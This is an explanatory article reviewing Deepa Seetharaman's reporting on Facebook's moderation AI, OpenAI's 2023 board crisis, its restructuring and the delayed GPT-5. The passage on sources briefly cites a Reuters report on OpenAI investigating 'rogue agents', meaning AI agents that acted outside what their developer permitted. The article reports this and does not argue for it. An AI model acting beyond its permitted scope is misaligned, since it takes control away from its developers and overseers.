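# Deepa Seetharaman's reporting on OpenAI and the AI industry

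## Who is Deepa Seetharaman, and how did she come to cover AI?

Deepa Seetharaman is a technology correspondent for Reuters in San Francisco. She covers artificial intelligence, particularly OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Before joining Reuters, she spent ten years at The Wall Street Journal, where she was the lead reporter on Facebook and later covered AI. She writes news rather than opinion, and she produced much of her best-known work with colleagues.

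### From Detroit to Facebook

Seetharaman earned a journalism degree from Northwestern University in 2008 and began her career at Reuters. She covered the stock market, the car industry and e-commerce there, according to the National Press Foundation. She reported on cars from Detroit, then moved to San Francisco to write about Amazon and eBay. In 2012 she was a finalist for a Gerald Loeb Award, a business journalism prize, for her reporting on the finances of the United Auto Workers union, according to the trade site Talking Biz News.

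Insurance Journal, which republishes Reuters stories, still lists some of her work from those years. She and Bernie Woodall reported that Toyota had agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle class actions over unintended acceleration. She and Tim Hepher reported that Airbus had warned airlines about lithium batteries almost a year before two safety incidents grounded Boeing's 787. These are ordinary corporate stories, but they address what a company knew about a risk and when, a question she later asked about Facebook.

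Seetharaman joined the Journal in March 2015 and began covering Facebook. *WSJ shuffles media reporters, has openings* (Roush, 2018) reprints a December 2018 memo in which the Journal's business editor, Jamie Heller, told staff that Seetharaman would move to "a more thematic beat around social media" after parental leave and that another reporter would take over the core corporate coverage. Heller praised her scoop on turmoil among Facebook's leaders and her work with Kirsten Grind on the company's internal thinking.

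After that she covered technology and politics, then AI. She left the Journal in spring 2025, which Roush (2025) reported on April 30 in *WSJ tech reporter Seetharaman departing*. By October she was back at Reuters, covering OpenAI. Jeff Horwitz, a Journal colleague who had led their biggest joint project, had moved there in June.

That project was the Facebook Files, the Journal's 2021 series based on internal Facebook documents, which won the two awards her biographies usually list. Horwitz and the Journal's staff received the George Polk Award for Business Reporting. The judges, quoted in Medill Magazine, cited evidence that Facebook had ignored internal findings about harm to teenage girls and about anger and extremism on its platforms, and that top executives had rejected fixes they feared would reduce profit or cause political friction. The series won the Loeb Award for beat reporting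 in September 2022, and Roush (2022) listed Seetharaman among the eight winners. Horwitz obtained the documents, and both prizes recognize a team's work on Facebook that predates Seetharaman's reporting on OpenAI.

### The story about Facebook's moderation software

One installment of the series, "Facebook Says AI Will Clean Up the Platform. Its Own Engineers Have Doubts," was about AI. PYMNTS dates it to Sunday, October 17, 2021. *Social Media Harms as a Trilemma* (2023), an academic paper, credits the article to Seetharaman, Horwitz and Justin Scheck in its reference list.

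The software at issue is a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories. Engineers train it on posts that people have already labeled, for instance as hate speech or not. It then gives each new post a score that estimates how likely the post is to break the rule. Facebook sets the thresholds that determine what happens next. If the score is very high, the system deletes the post automatically. If it is middling, Facebook may show the post to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers in 2020, when, as Fortune (2020) reported, it began using AI to order the posts they saw. Posts that looked most severe and most likely to spread came first.

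Lowering the threshold catches more hate speech but also deletes more innocent posts, such as one in which somebody describes abuse they have received. Raising it has the opposite effect.

Facebook's software caught very little, according to company estimates that Frances Haugen, a whistleblower, had passed to the Journal. Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) reports that in March 2021 Facebook staff estimated that the posts its AI removed accounted for 3 to 5 percent of the views of hate speech on the platform, up from 2 percent two years earlier. For violence and incitement the figure was 0.6 percent. ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021) gives that last figure as a share of content rather than of views, a difference that matters if a few posts draw most of the audience.

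To get these estimates, the staff ran the AI tools on a sample of posts, had human moderators assess the results, and applied the resulting fraction to the whole platform. A senior engineer wrote in 2019 that Facebook "possibly never will have a model that captures even a majority of integrity harms," meaning content that breaks its rules. The engineer thought it would be very hard to catch more than 10 to 20 percent of such content in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy.

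Low detection rates also weakened penalties that depended on catching violations. Facebook counted strikes against groups that broke its rules, and a data scientist pointed out in 2020 that if the company missed 95 percent of violations, a group might have to commit 100 of them to collect five strikes.

Facebook's AI mislabeled videos of cockfights as car crashes, which puzzled the company's researchers for weeks, according to ETCentric. It labeled livestreams by mass shooters as paintball games or a trip through a car wash. In Afghanistan, where Facebook had no dictionary of slurs in the local languages, the company estimated that it identified 0.23 percent of the hate speech on its platform.

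Facebook spent $104 million on human moderation in 2019, according to Ars Technica's account of the Journal's story, and about three quarters of that went to responding to users' reports. That year, Facebook set a goal of cutting the cost of reviewing hate speech by 15 percent. It also made reports harder to file, and one author conceded in an internal report that "we may have moved the needle too far." Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, told the Journal that the company had since removed some, but not all, of those hurdles.

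All this was hard to reconcile with the company's public statements. In November 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he expected its systems to "proactively detect the vast majority of problematic content" by the end of 2019.

### Facebook's reply, and a worked example

Stone did not offer the Journal a higher removal figure, but said the percentages left out other measures, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people. He said Facebook judged itself by prevalence, or how often users see content that breaks the rules. Rosen (2021), the company's vice president of integrity, argued for that measure in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, which put prevalence at 0.05 percent, or five views in every 10,000, after a fall of almost half in three quarters. He wrote that Facebook kept a high threshold for automatic deletion because a lower one would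 harm people who describe or condemn hate speech.

Facebook also published a "proactive rate," the share of the hate speech it removed that its systems had found before any user reported it. By then the rate was above 97 percent. It doesn't count hate speech that nobody removed, and Rosen said it "doesn't tell us what we are missing." Making it harder for users to report posts also raises the rate, because the software then has more time to find them first.

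A hypothetical example shows how all three numbers can be true at once. Suppose users view posts 10 million times in a day. Hateful posts account for 5,000 of those views, because there are 1,000 of them and each gets five views. The AI removes 49 of the hateful posts after their five views, and moderators remove one more because a user reported it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
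| Prevalence | 5,000 hateful views out of 10 million views | 0.05% |
| Share of hateful views from posts the AI removed | 245 views out of 5,000 | 4.9% |
| Proactive rate | 49 removed posts out of 50 | 98% |

Prevalence is low here mainly because hate speech is a small part of what people look at, and it would be just as low if the AI had removed nothing after those views. Suppose that a year earlier each hateful post had drawn ten views instead of five, and that Facebook then ranked the posts lower. Prevalence would have halved from 0.1 percent without Facebook deleting any more posts. Actual prevalence also fell by about half, from 10 or 11 views per 10,000 in November 2020 to five in October 2021, and Rosen credited better AI with a significant portion of the drop.

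The reply has some merit, and it shows a limit in the Journal's most striking number. The 3 to 5 percent figure counts only hate speech that was removed, not posts that the classifier recognized and pushed down the feed without deleting. The share that the AI could recognize could therefore be a good deal higher.

But prevalence has a weakness too, because it is an average. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, had objected a year earlier that the rate at the time could mean as many as 10 billion views of hate speech a week. It added that Facebook's algorithms can amplify exposure for people who already seek it out. Facebook told Fortune (2020) that nobody should use the metric to make assumptions about the average user's experience, which nearly concedes the objection. A worldwide average would also almost completely hide the rate in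 a country like Afghanistan.

On balance, the story holds up. Rosen disputed what the documents meant and said the coverage created a false narrative, but he gave no competing estimate of how much the AI removed. The doubts in the headline came from Facebook's own engineers, and their estimates, at least for hate speech, are very hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's forecast.

Company insiders also told the Journal that Facebook's leaders worried more about deleting too much than too little, so engineers favored models that avoid false alarms. Users surveyed worldwide ranked mistaken deletions as their lowest concern. More users in the US were concerned about them, but hate speech and violence still ranked first.

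### Sources, comment and bylines

The moderation story uses several kinds of evidence, and most of Seetharaman's later work on OpenAI uses some mix of them. Internal documents are usually the strongest, because they record what employees wrote at the time, before anyone knew a reporter would read it. They can still mislead if the selection is one-sided, which was roughly Rosen's complaint.

Reporters also rely on insiders they do not name. News agencies and newspapers call them "people familiar with the matter", and the reporters know who they are. Employees ask for anonymity because they could lose their jobs for talking. Readers therefore cannot judge these sources' motives or how close they were to events, and have to rely on the article's wording. Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026), for example, relies on "two people briefed on the matter" for its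 account of OpenAI's inquiry into its rogue agents (Reuters' term for AI agents that act outside what their developer permitted). Two sources are better than one, though both may have heard the same thing from the same person. "Briefed" also suggests that they were told about the inquiry, which is weaker than having worked on it.

Reporters normally put their findings to the company before publication and print its response, which is worth reading closely. A complaint about missing context, like Stone's, differs from a flat denial because it often leaves the fact undisputed. A refusal to comment confirms nothing.

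A shared byline does not show which reporter found what. Wire stories may also end with a credit line naming who did the reporting, which helps a little. Agencies sell their stories to many outlets, so copies of a single Reuters report can appear on a dozen websites.

News reporters generally keep their opinions out of print, and Seetharaman has shared few of hers elsewhere. In October 2025 she spent a week at the University of Wisconsin–Madison as a visiting journalist, where she led a panel on AI "beyond the headlines" and moderated a session on how academics can work with the media. The Wisconsin School of Business's account of the visit (2025) doesn't quote any of her views on AI.

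In January 2026, Seetharaman spoke at a briefing for journalists on copyright lawsuits against AI companies. She described an argument she often hears in defense of training AI on other people's writing, that the system is like somebody who visits a library and reads every book, except that it remembers them all. The National Press Foundation's write-up, *From Anthropic, to OpenAI, to Midjourney, the Lawsuits are Piling Up* (2026), does not show her endorsing the comparison. She urged reporters to watch discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents, because it "helps understand how the companies" think about the material they train on. Her interest in internal documents fits her earlier work on the Facebook Files.

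### OpenAI as she found it

OpenAI was an odd company to cover. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a charity, with the stated aim of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power they came to want, so in 2019 OpenAI created a commercial arm that could take investors' money and give staff a stake. It capped investors' returns at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the main investor, starting with $1 billion in 2019 and adding billions more later. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization, and its duty was to the charity's mission rather than to investors. On paper, a handful of directors could overrule the investors funding the company. This arrangement came under severe strain in the board crisis of 2023, and OpenAI reworked it in 2025.

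## What did her reporting show about who controls OpenAI?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within five days he was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were set to leave the board. The Wall Street Journal's reporters had no warning. In *Artificial* (2024), the Journal's podcast series on OpenAI, one recalls hearing the news on the way to buy a sandwich and another while leading a Girl Scout troop in the woods. Seetharaman and her colleagues had to piece the story together afterward, largely from people who had taken a side.

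### Four votes out of six

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley of the Rand Corporation, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever sided with the outsiders, which gave them a majority.

The four directors had a majority partly because the board had shrunk. On the old board of nine, they would have been one vote short. Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin (2023), in *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Showdown at OpenAI*, reported that three directors had left over the previous year, most notably LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who had backed the plan for a commercial arm. Those who remained were less loyal to Altman.

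*Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, a long Journal profile from December 24, 2023, with Seetharaman as the first-named author, reported that the directors kept their plan to fire Altman secret because they feared his influence in Silicon Valley. They gave Microsoft only minutes' notice. Brockman lost his board seat the same day Altman was fired, and quit. Altman's friends, including Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, made calls on his behalf, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. The board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, but Shear was an ally of Chesky's and helped make Altman's return possible. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers.

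The nonprofit's board had the right to fire Altman, but in practice it needed the consent of employees, who could quit, and of Microsoft, which supplied much of the computing power. The directors backed down because they might otherwise have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff, not because anyone with legal authority overruled them.

### Why the board fired him

*Behind the Scenes* described a slow loss of trust behind the firing rather than any single incident. People familiar with the board's thinking said directors felt they had to "double-check nearly everything" Altman told them. His growing list of outside AI ventures also worried the directors because it raised questions about how OpenAI's technology might be used. Altman's defenders told Hagey and colleagues that they knew of no specific episodes that would justify such distrust.

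McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) put more weight on ideas in *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*. The article was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and considers advanced AI one of the gravest dangers to humanity. The subheading presented the firing as a sign of the movement's influence and of its view that AI development must slow down.

Two weeks later, Toner, who had ties to the movement, gave Seetharaman and Meghan Bobrowsky a different reason in an interview. She said the decision was about trust, not AI safety, as Robison (2023) recounts in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*. She declined to discuss specifics, but she described a call in which an OpenAI lawyer told the directors that they would breach their legal duties if they did not resign at once and the company collapsed. Toner considered this an intimidation tactic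 and replied that even OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That remark sounds reckless for a company director, but it is defensible for the director of a charity.

Toner had an interest in saying that ideology played no part in Altman's firing. But the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the summary OpenAI published in March 2024 supported her account on this point. According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI never released the full report.

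Effective altruism is therefore the weakest of these explanations for the vote, though the movement did matter to the quarrel that preceded it. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that praised a rival, Anthropic, for holding back its chatbot, and Altman told her she had harmed OpenAI. Two days before the firing, OpenAI executives in a Slack channel that included Sutskever were discussing how to distance the company further from the movement. Some of the evidence about effective altruism therefore concerns why Altman's side wanted Toner off the board rather than why the directors wanted to remove Altman.

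The December profile gave the most detail. In early October, Sutskever had recommended firing Altman and had given fellow directors about 20 examples of times he believed Altman had misled executives. He complained that Altman set employees against one another and promised the same resources or responsibilities to two people at once. The trigger was the promotion of another researcher, Jakub Pachocki. Other senior executives raised similar concerns with the outside directors. Altman had also given one director the false impression that another wanted Toner removed, according to people familiar with the matter.

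The profile found the same pattern earlier in Altman's career. Senior employees at Loopt, his first startup, twice urged its board to remove him. In 2019 the leaders of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran, asked him to resign. Named sources described this episode in milder terms than unnamed ones did. Paul Graham, who co-founded the incubator, told the Journal it "would be wrong to use the word 'fired'" because Altman had agreed immediately.

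OpenAI replied that its senior leaders had unanimously asked for Altman's return and that over 95 percent of employees had signed a letter supporting him. That shows he was popular but does not address whether he had misled the board. Sutskever's lawyer said some accounts of his client's actions were inaccurate but did not say which.

### How the account has held up

Toner filled in some of the missing detail in a May 2024 interview, reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

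Keach Hagey's book on Altman, which the Journal excerpted in March 2025, gives an example. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Altman had told the board that a safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, when it had approved only one. This makes trust and safety harder to separate than Toner's first interview suggested. The directors may not have wanted to slow OpenAI down, but they could not supervise its safety work if they couldn't believe what Altman told them about it.

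Hagey also showed that much of the case came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who became interim chief executive when the board fired Altman and then supported his return. The Journal's 2023 stories had mentioned complaints from senior executives without naming her. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the excerpt by far the most complete account of the affair. He had argued from the start that talk of a safety-driven coup was a false story spread largely by Altman's allies. He was pleased that the excerpt confirmed his view, which is a reason to discount his praise a little.

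The excerpt is only a partly independent check, because Hagey had co-written the 2023 stories and may have returned to the same people. Sutskever's sworn testimony is better evidence. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of pitting executives against one another. Those accusations closely match the December 2023 profile, including the complaint about rivalries.

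Sutskever also said in the deposition that much of his material had come from Murati, that he had not checked some of it with the people involved, and that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. The Journal was right about what the directors believed and why they acted. It is much less certain that every example in the memo was true, and several accounts that appear separate may have come from Murati.

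In February 2024, Seetharaman reported, under her byline alone, that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating whether OpenAI's investors had been misled and was examining Altman's internal communications. Fortune (2024) repeated the report the next day in an article about Altman's wealth. The existence of an investigation did not establish that investors had been misled, and according to WilmerHale's summary, the board had not acted because of statements to investors.

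### Altman's other companies

Jin, Dotan and Hagey (2024), not Seetharaman, wrote the Journal's main story on Altman's investments, but it fits closely with her work. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* reported that many companies he had backed did business with OpenAI or benefited from the AI boom it had started. He owned no stake in OpenAI and was paid $65,000 a year. His wealth came from investments in hundreds of startups.

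Altman has said he doesn't want the temptation of wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI. But having no stake in OpenAI makes one kind of conflict worse. Suppose a chief executive owns 10 percent of an energy startup, and his main company overpays it by $100 million for electricity. His stake in the startup could gain about $10 million. If he has no stake in the main company, he keeps that whole gain, whereas if he owned 10 percent of it, he would lose about as much there.

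Wired reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $51 million of chips from a startup in which Altman had invested. Such a deal might still be good for OpenAI, but companies usually guard against conflicts of interest by having people without a stake decide. Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, told the Journal that Altman had followed the company's policies and been transparent about his investments.

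That reply is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it because most of the holdings are in private companies that publish little. The Journal later reported that Altman had pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit at JPMorgan, which he used to make more investments. Disclosure to the board works only if it is complete, and Toner complained that the board had not been fully informed about the startup fund. OpenAI removed Altman's ownership of that fund in 2024.

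### The departures of 2024

Arguments inside the company continued after Altman returned. Murati resigned on September 25, 2024, and chief research officer Bob McGrew and research vice president Barret Zoph announced their departures the same day. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led a team working on how to control very advanced AI, had left in May.

The Journal published Seetharaman's account, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, two days after Murati resigned. More than 20 researchers and executives had left that year, according to Slashdot's summary of the same title. Employees complained of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, and Altman's promotional travel had reportedly left him detached from daily operations.

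OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Staff told Seetharaman that safety testers hadn't been given enough time. They also said that an analysis after the release found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, meaning its ability to change what people believe or get them to do something dangerous.

The first part is well supported. The Washington Post had reported in July that OpenAI squeezed the tests into one week. OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

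The claim about persuasion is harder to assess. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, published in August, rated persuasion a "medium" risk, slightly above the threshold between "low" and "medium." If the staff meant that threshold, the model had exceeded it, but OpenAI's rules still allowed the release of a model rated medium. The complaint about timing holds either way, since a company cannot use an analysis it finishes after a launch to decide whether to launch.

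The departures themselves are weaker evidence, because people left for various reasons. Altman said that Murati, McGrew and Zoph had made their decisions independently and amicably. AI researchers were also in very high demand, and both Sutskever and Murati went on to found AI companies. But the complaints about safety did not come only from the Journal's unnamed sources. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, had reported that OpenAI never gave the team the 20 percent of its computing power it had promised.

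### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

Seetharaman's headline attributed the strain to OpenAI's attempt to become a normal business. The company was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and Altman had told staff that the nonprofit would no longer control the commercial arm, as Fortune (2024) reported on October 1. Investors had reason to want this change because the old structure capped their returns and the nonprofit's board had come close to destroying the company in November 2023.

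In *The Big Changes Tearing OpenAI Apart*, a Wall Street Journal podcast episode, Seetharaman discussed OpenAI's decision to become a for-profit corporation and what the program notes call a "permanent change to OpenAI's ethos." OpenAI insisted that the nonprofit would survive. A spokesman told Fortune (2024) that the nonprofit was "core" to the mission but did not explain what it would do.

Under the plan that OpenAI published in December 2024, the nonprofit would continue to exist but would no longer control the business. It would receive shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and that corporation would run the business. Critics and some former employees objected. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In May 2025,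 after talks with both offices, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It completed the restructuring that October.

| | Before the change | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The corporation's own board | Directors whom the nonprofit appoints and can remove |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
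| What the nonprofit gets | Anything above the caps | Shares | About 26 percent of the shares, plus a right to more if the company's value rises enough |

Seetharaman's 2024 reporting correctly described OpenAI's restructuring plan, but OpenAI later changed it. Investors got the ordinary shares they wanted, while the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power its board had used to fire Sam Altman in 2023.

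How much that power matters depends on who holds it. When the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and Altman was on both, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. If they did fall out with Altman, the employees and investors who forced the last board to back down would have even more money at stake than before.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others, tried to settle in court who controls it. Hagey, Jin, Dana Mattioli and Josh Dawsey, not Seetharaman, wrote the Journal's long history of his feud with Altman. The Greek news site To Vima republished it in February 2025.

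Musk sued in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in August. He mainly claimed that Altman had broken their original agreement that OpenAI would put the public good ahead of profit. In February 2025 he also led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. He believed Altman planned to undervalue them in the restructuring, and a large outside offer made a low price harder to defend. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid, and Taylor called it an attempt to disrupt a competitor.

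OpenAI argued in its defense that Musk objected only after failing to get control himself. Emails filed in court partly support this. In 2017, when the founders discussed creating a for-profit company, Musk demanded majority control and the job of chief executive, according to one of them. Brockman and Sutskever answered that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and did not want a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Musk left early in 2018. By the time of the trial, he also owned a rival, xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX had acquired.

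These facts bear more on Musk's motives than on whether OpenAI broke a promise. The jury did not decide whether it had. On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he planned to appeal.

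## Did her reports on scarce data, a late GPT-5 and the AI race hold up?

Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, largely because Altman predicted that its next big model, GPT-5, would be a "significant leap forward." Seetharaman wrote two stories that year on why the leap might come late. The Journal published the first, "For Data-Guzzling AI Companies, the Internet Is Too Small," on April 1, 2024.

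### How much text a bigger model needs

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trained hundreds of models to find the best way to use a fixed amount of computing power. They concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with 100 times the computing power should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text.

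Seetharaman took her figures from Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. He estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on as many as 12 trillion tokens, and that a model like GPT-5 would need 60 trillion to 100 trillion if the growth continued. A developer that used all the high-quality text and images available could still be 10 trillion to 20 trillion tokens short, or more.

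Subtracting the shortfall from the need implies a supply of 50 trillion tokens at the low end (60 minus 10) and 80 trillion at the high end (100 minus 20). These estimates aren't quite consistent, since the supply shouldn't depend on how much GPT-5 needs. If only 50 trillion good tokens existed, a model that needed 100 trillion would be 50 trillion short, not 20 trillion. The shortfall was a fairly small gap between two large, uncertain numbers, so a moderate error in either could eliminate it.

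The estimate of how much data GPT-5 would need was not too high. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff saying that each whole GPT number conventionally stood for a hundredfold increase. If that refers to computing power, then under DeepMind's rule GPT-5 would need ten times as much text as GPT-4, or 120 trillion tokens.

The estimate of supply changed quickly. In June 2024 Villalobos and his colleagues put the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. They had become more optimistic partly because of evidence that well-filtered web pages could match curated text, and that a model could read the same text several times with little loss. On the new central estimate, even the version of GPT-5 that needed the most data would use only a third of the stock. Seetharaman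 had reported the earlier estimate fairly, telling readers that Epoch AI planned to push its date back to 2028. But her headline was too strong, and by June the new estimate no longer showed the shortfall she had described.

She also described what the companies were trying. OpenAI had discussed training GPT-5 on transcripts of public YouTube videos, according to people familiar with the matter. This was plausible, since The New York Times reported five days later that OpenAI had already transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. Another idea was a market in which developers would pay data owners according to how much their data improved a model. The startup DatologyAI was working on choosing better data and feeding it to models in a better order.

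The most contested remedy was synthetic data, training material produced by AI models rather than people. A model that learns from another model's ordinary output can copy its errors and lose the variety of human writing. The risk is smaller where software can check the output, for instance by running generated code to see if it works. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Seetharaman that some kinds of synthetic data could help. His view has held up, as in 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba said it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, including mathematics and code written by its earlier models.

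### The GPT-5 that became GPT-4.5

The second story, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), appeared on December 20, 2024. It reported that OpenAI had been working on GPT-5, code-named Orion, for more than 18 months. Microsoft had expected to see the model around the middle of 2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, and each time the result fell short of what researchers hoped for.

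The trouble began in mid-2023 with a run called Arrakis, which also tested a new design. It went so slowly that a full-sized version looked likely to take extremely long and cost far too much. Researchers changed the design and decided they needed more varied data. After some smaller trials, they started another large run in May 2024 and expected it to last until November. Once it was under way, they discovered that the data was less varied than they had thought, a flaw the small trials had not revealed. OpenAI had spent too much to start again, so researchers looked for more data to add during the run.

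People close to the project told her that Orion was, at best, better than OpenAI's existing products, but not by enough to justify the cost of keeping it running.

The best-known number in the story is half a billion dollars. Seetharaman wrote that a six-month training run *can* cost around that much in computing alone, but Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* presents it as the cost of each of OpenAI's runs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* notes that she drew on public and private estimates, so the figure did not come from OpenAI's accounts. It is believable, since Epoch AI, relying on press reports, puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on training compute at $3 billion, of which one such run would be a sixth.

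OpenAI also began paying software engineers and mathematicians to create data for Orion from scratch by writing new code or solving problems and explaining how they did it. Seetharaman pointed out that a thousand people each writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token, that would take 150 days, and matching the 13 trillion tokens that her December story gave for GPT-4 would take more than 5,000 years. Handwritten data therefore could not replace the amount of text on the internet, so its value had to come from the explanations, which show a model how to work through a problem.

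That fitted OpenAI's other change of direction, toward models that reason at length before they answer. Developers train these models to write out intermediate steps and reward them when the final answer is correct, a method called reinforcement learning. Some of the computing that could have gone into a bigger model is then used to answer each question. OpenAI had released the first of these models, o1, in September 2024, and announced a much stronger one, o3, on the day Seetharaman's story appeared.

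Other reporters had published parts of this earlier. In October 2023, Victor and Holmes's *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback* described Arrakis as a project begun in late 2022 to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. Seetharaman gave a different purpose and timing, though both accounts describe a failure. According to Futurism, Bloomberg and The Information both reported in November 2024 that Orion improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Seetharaman added the history of the training runs and an explanation of what had gone wrong.

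Events soon strongly supported her reporting that Orion's quality did not justify its running costs. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, at prices that Fortune (2025) put at 15 to 30 times those of GPT-4o. That July, OpenAI withdrew it from the service it sells to software developers.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, more than a year after Microsoft had hoped to see it. It combined a fast model with one that reasons at length. Krietzberg (2025), in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, called it "more of an upgrade than a great leap forward." Seetharaman had written that it wasn't clear when, or if, the project would work. It did work, after OpenAI gave the name GPT-5, originally intended for Orion, to a different model.

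### Had scaling stopped working?

Others drew a much broader conclusion from the story. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, cited Seetharaman in arguing that making models bigger had stopped bringing worthwhile gains. Her former colleague Asa Fitch (2025), in *AI's Big Leaps Are Slowing. That Could Be a Good Thing*, wrote after GPT-5's release that models increasingly appeared to be plateauing.

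Seetharaman reported a delay, an estimated cost and a worry inside the labs. She described the plateau as something the industry was debating, and quoted Sutskever's remark that data is "the fossil fuel of AI." Only one line went further. It warned, near the top, that there might not be enough data in the world to make the new model smart enough, and that warning has held up poorly.

One reason is that bigger training runs were never the only way to improve a model. In a late 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running forum thread, the blogger nostalgebraist cites Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The best models' scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and OpenAI's models accounted for the change. OpenAI's progress therefore sped up in the same months that Orion was disappointing its researchers.

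The other reason concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text and the one that had gone wrong with Orion. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which uses log-perplexity, or loss, as its measure. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next token. A lower loss is better. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which the models have not seen in training.

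The losses below come secondhand from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Reversing the logarithm in a loss gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

| | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
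| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted lines to the data for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI makes as much progress in under six months as the fitted line shows for the preceding period of more than three years.

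The data refute the idea that pretraining had reached its limit, and Raschka interprets them the same way. But the slow progress before 2026 fits what Seetharaman reported. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, and the fitted line falls by less than that over the whole period up to the break.

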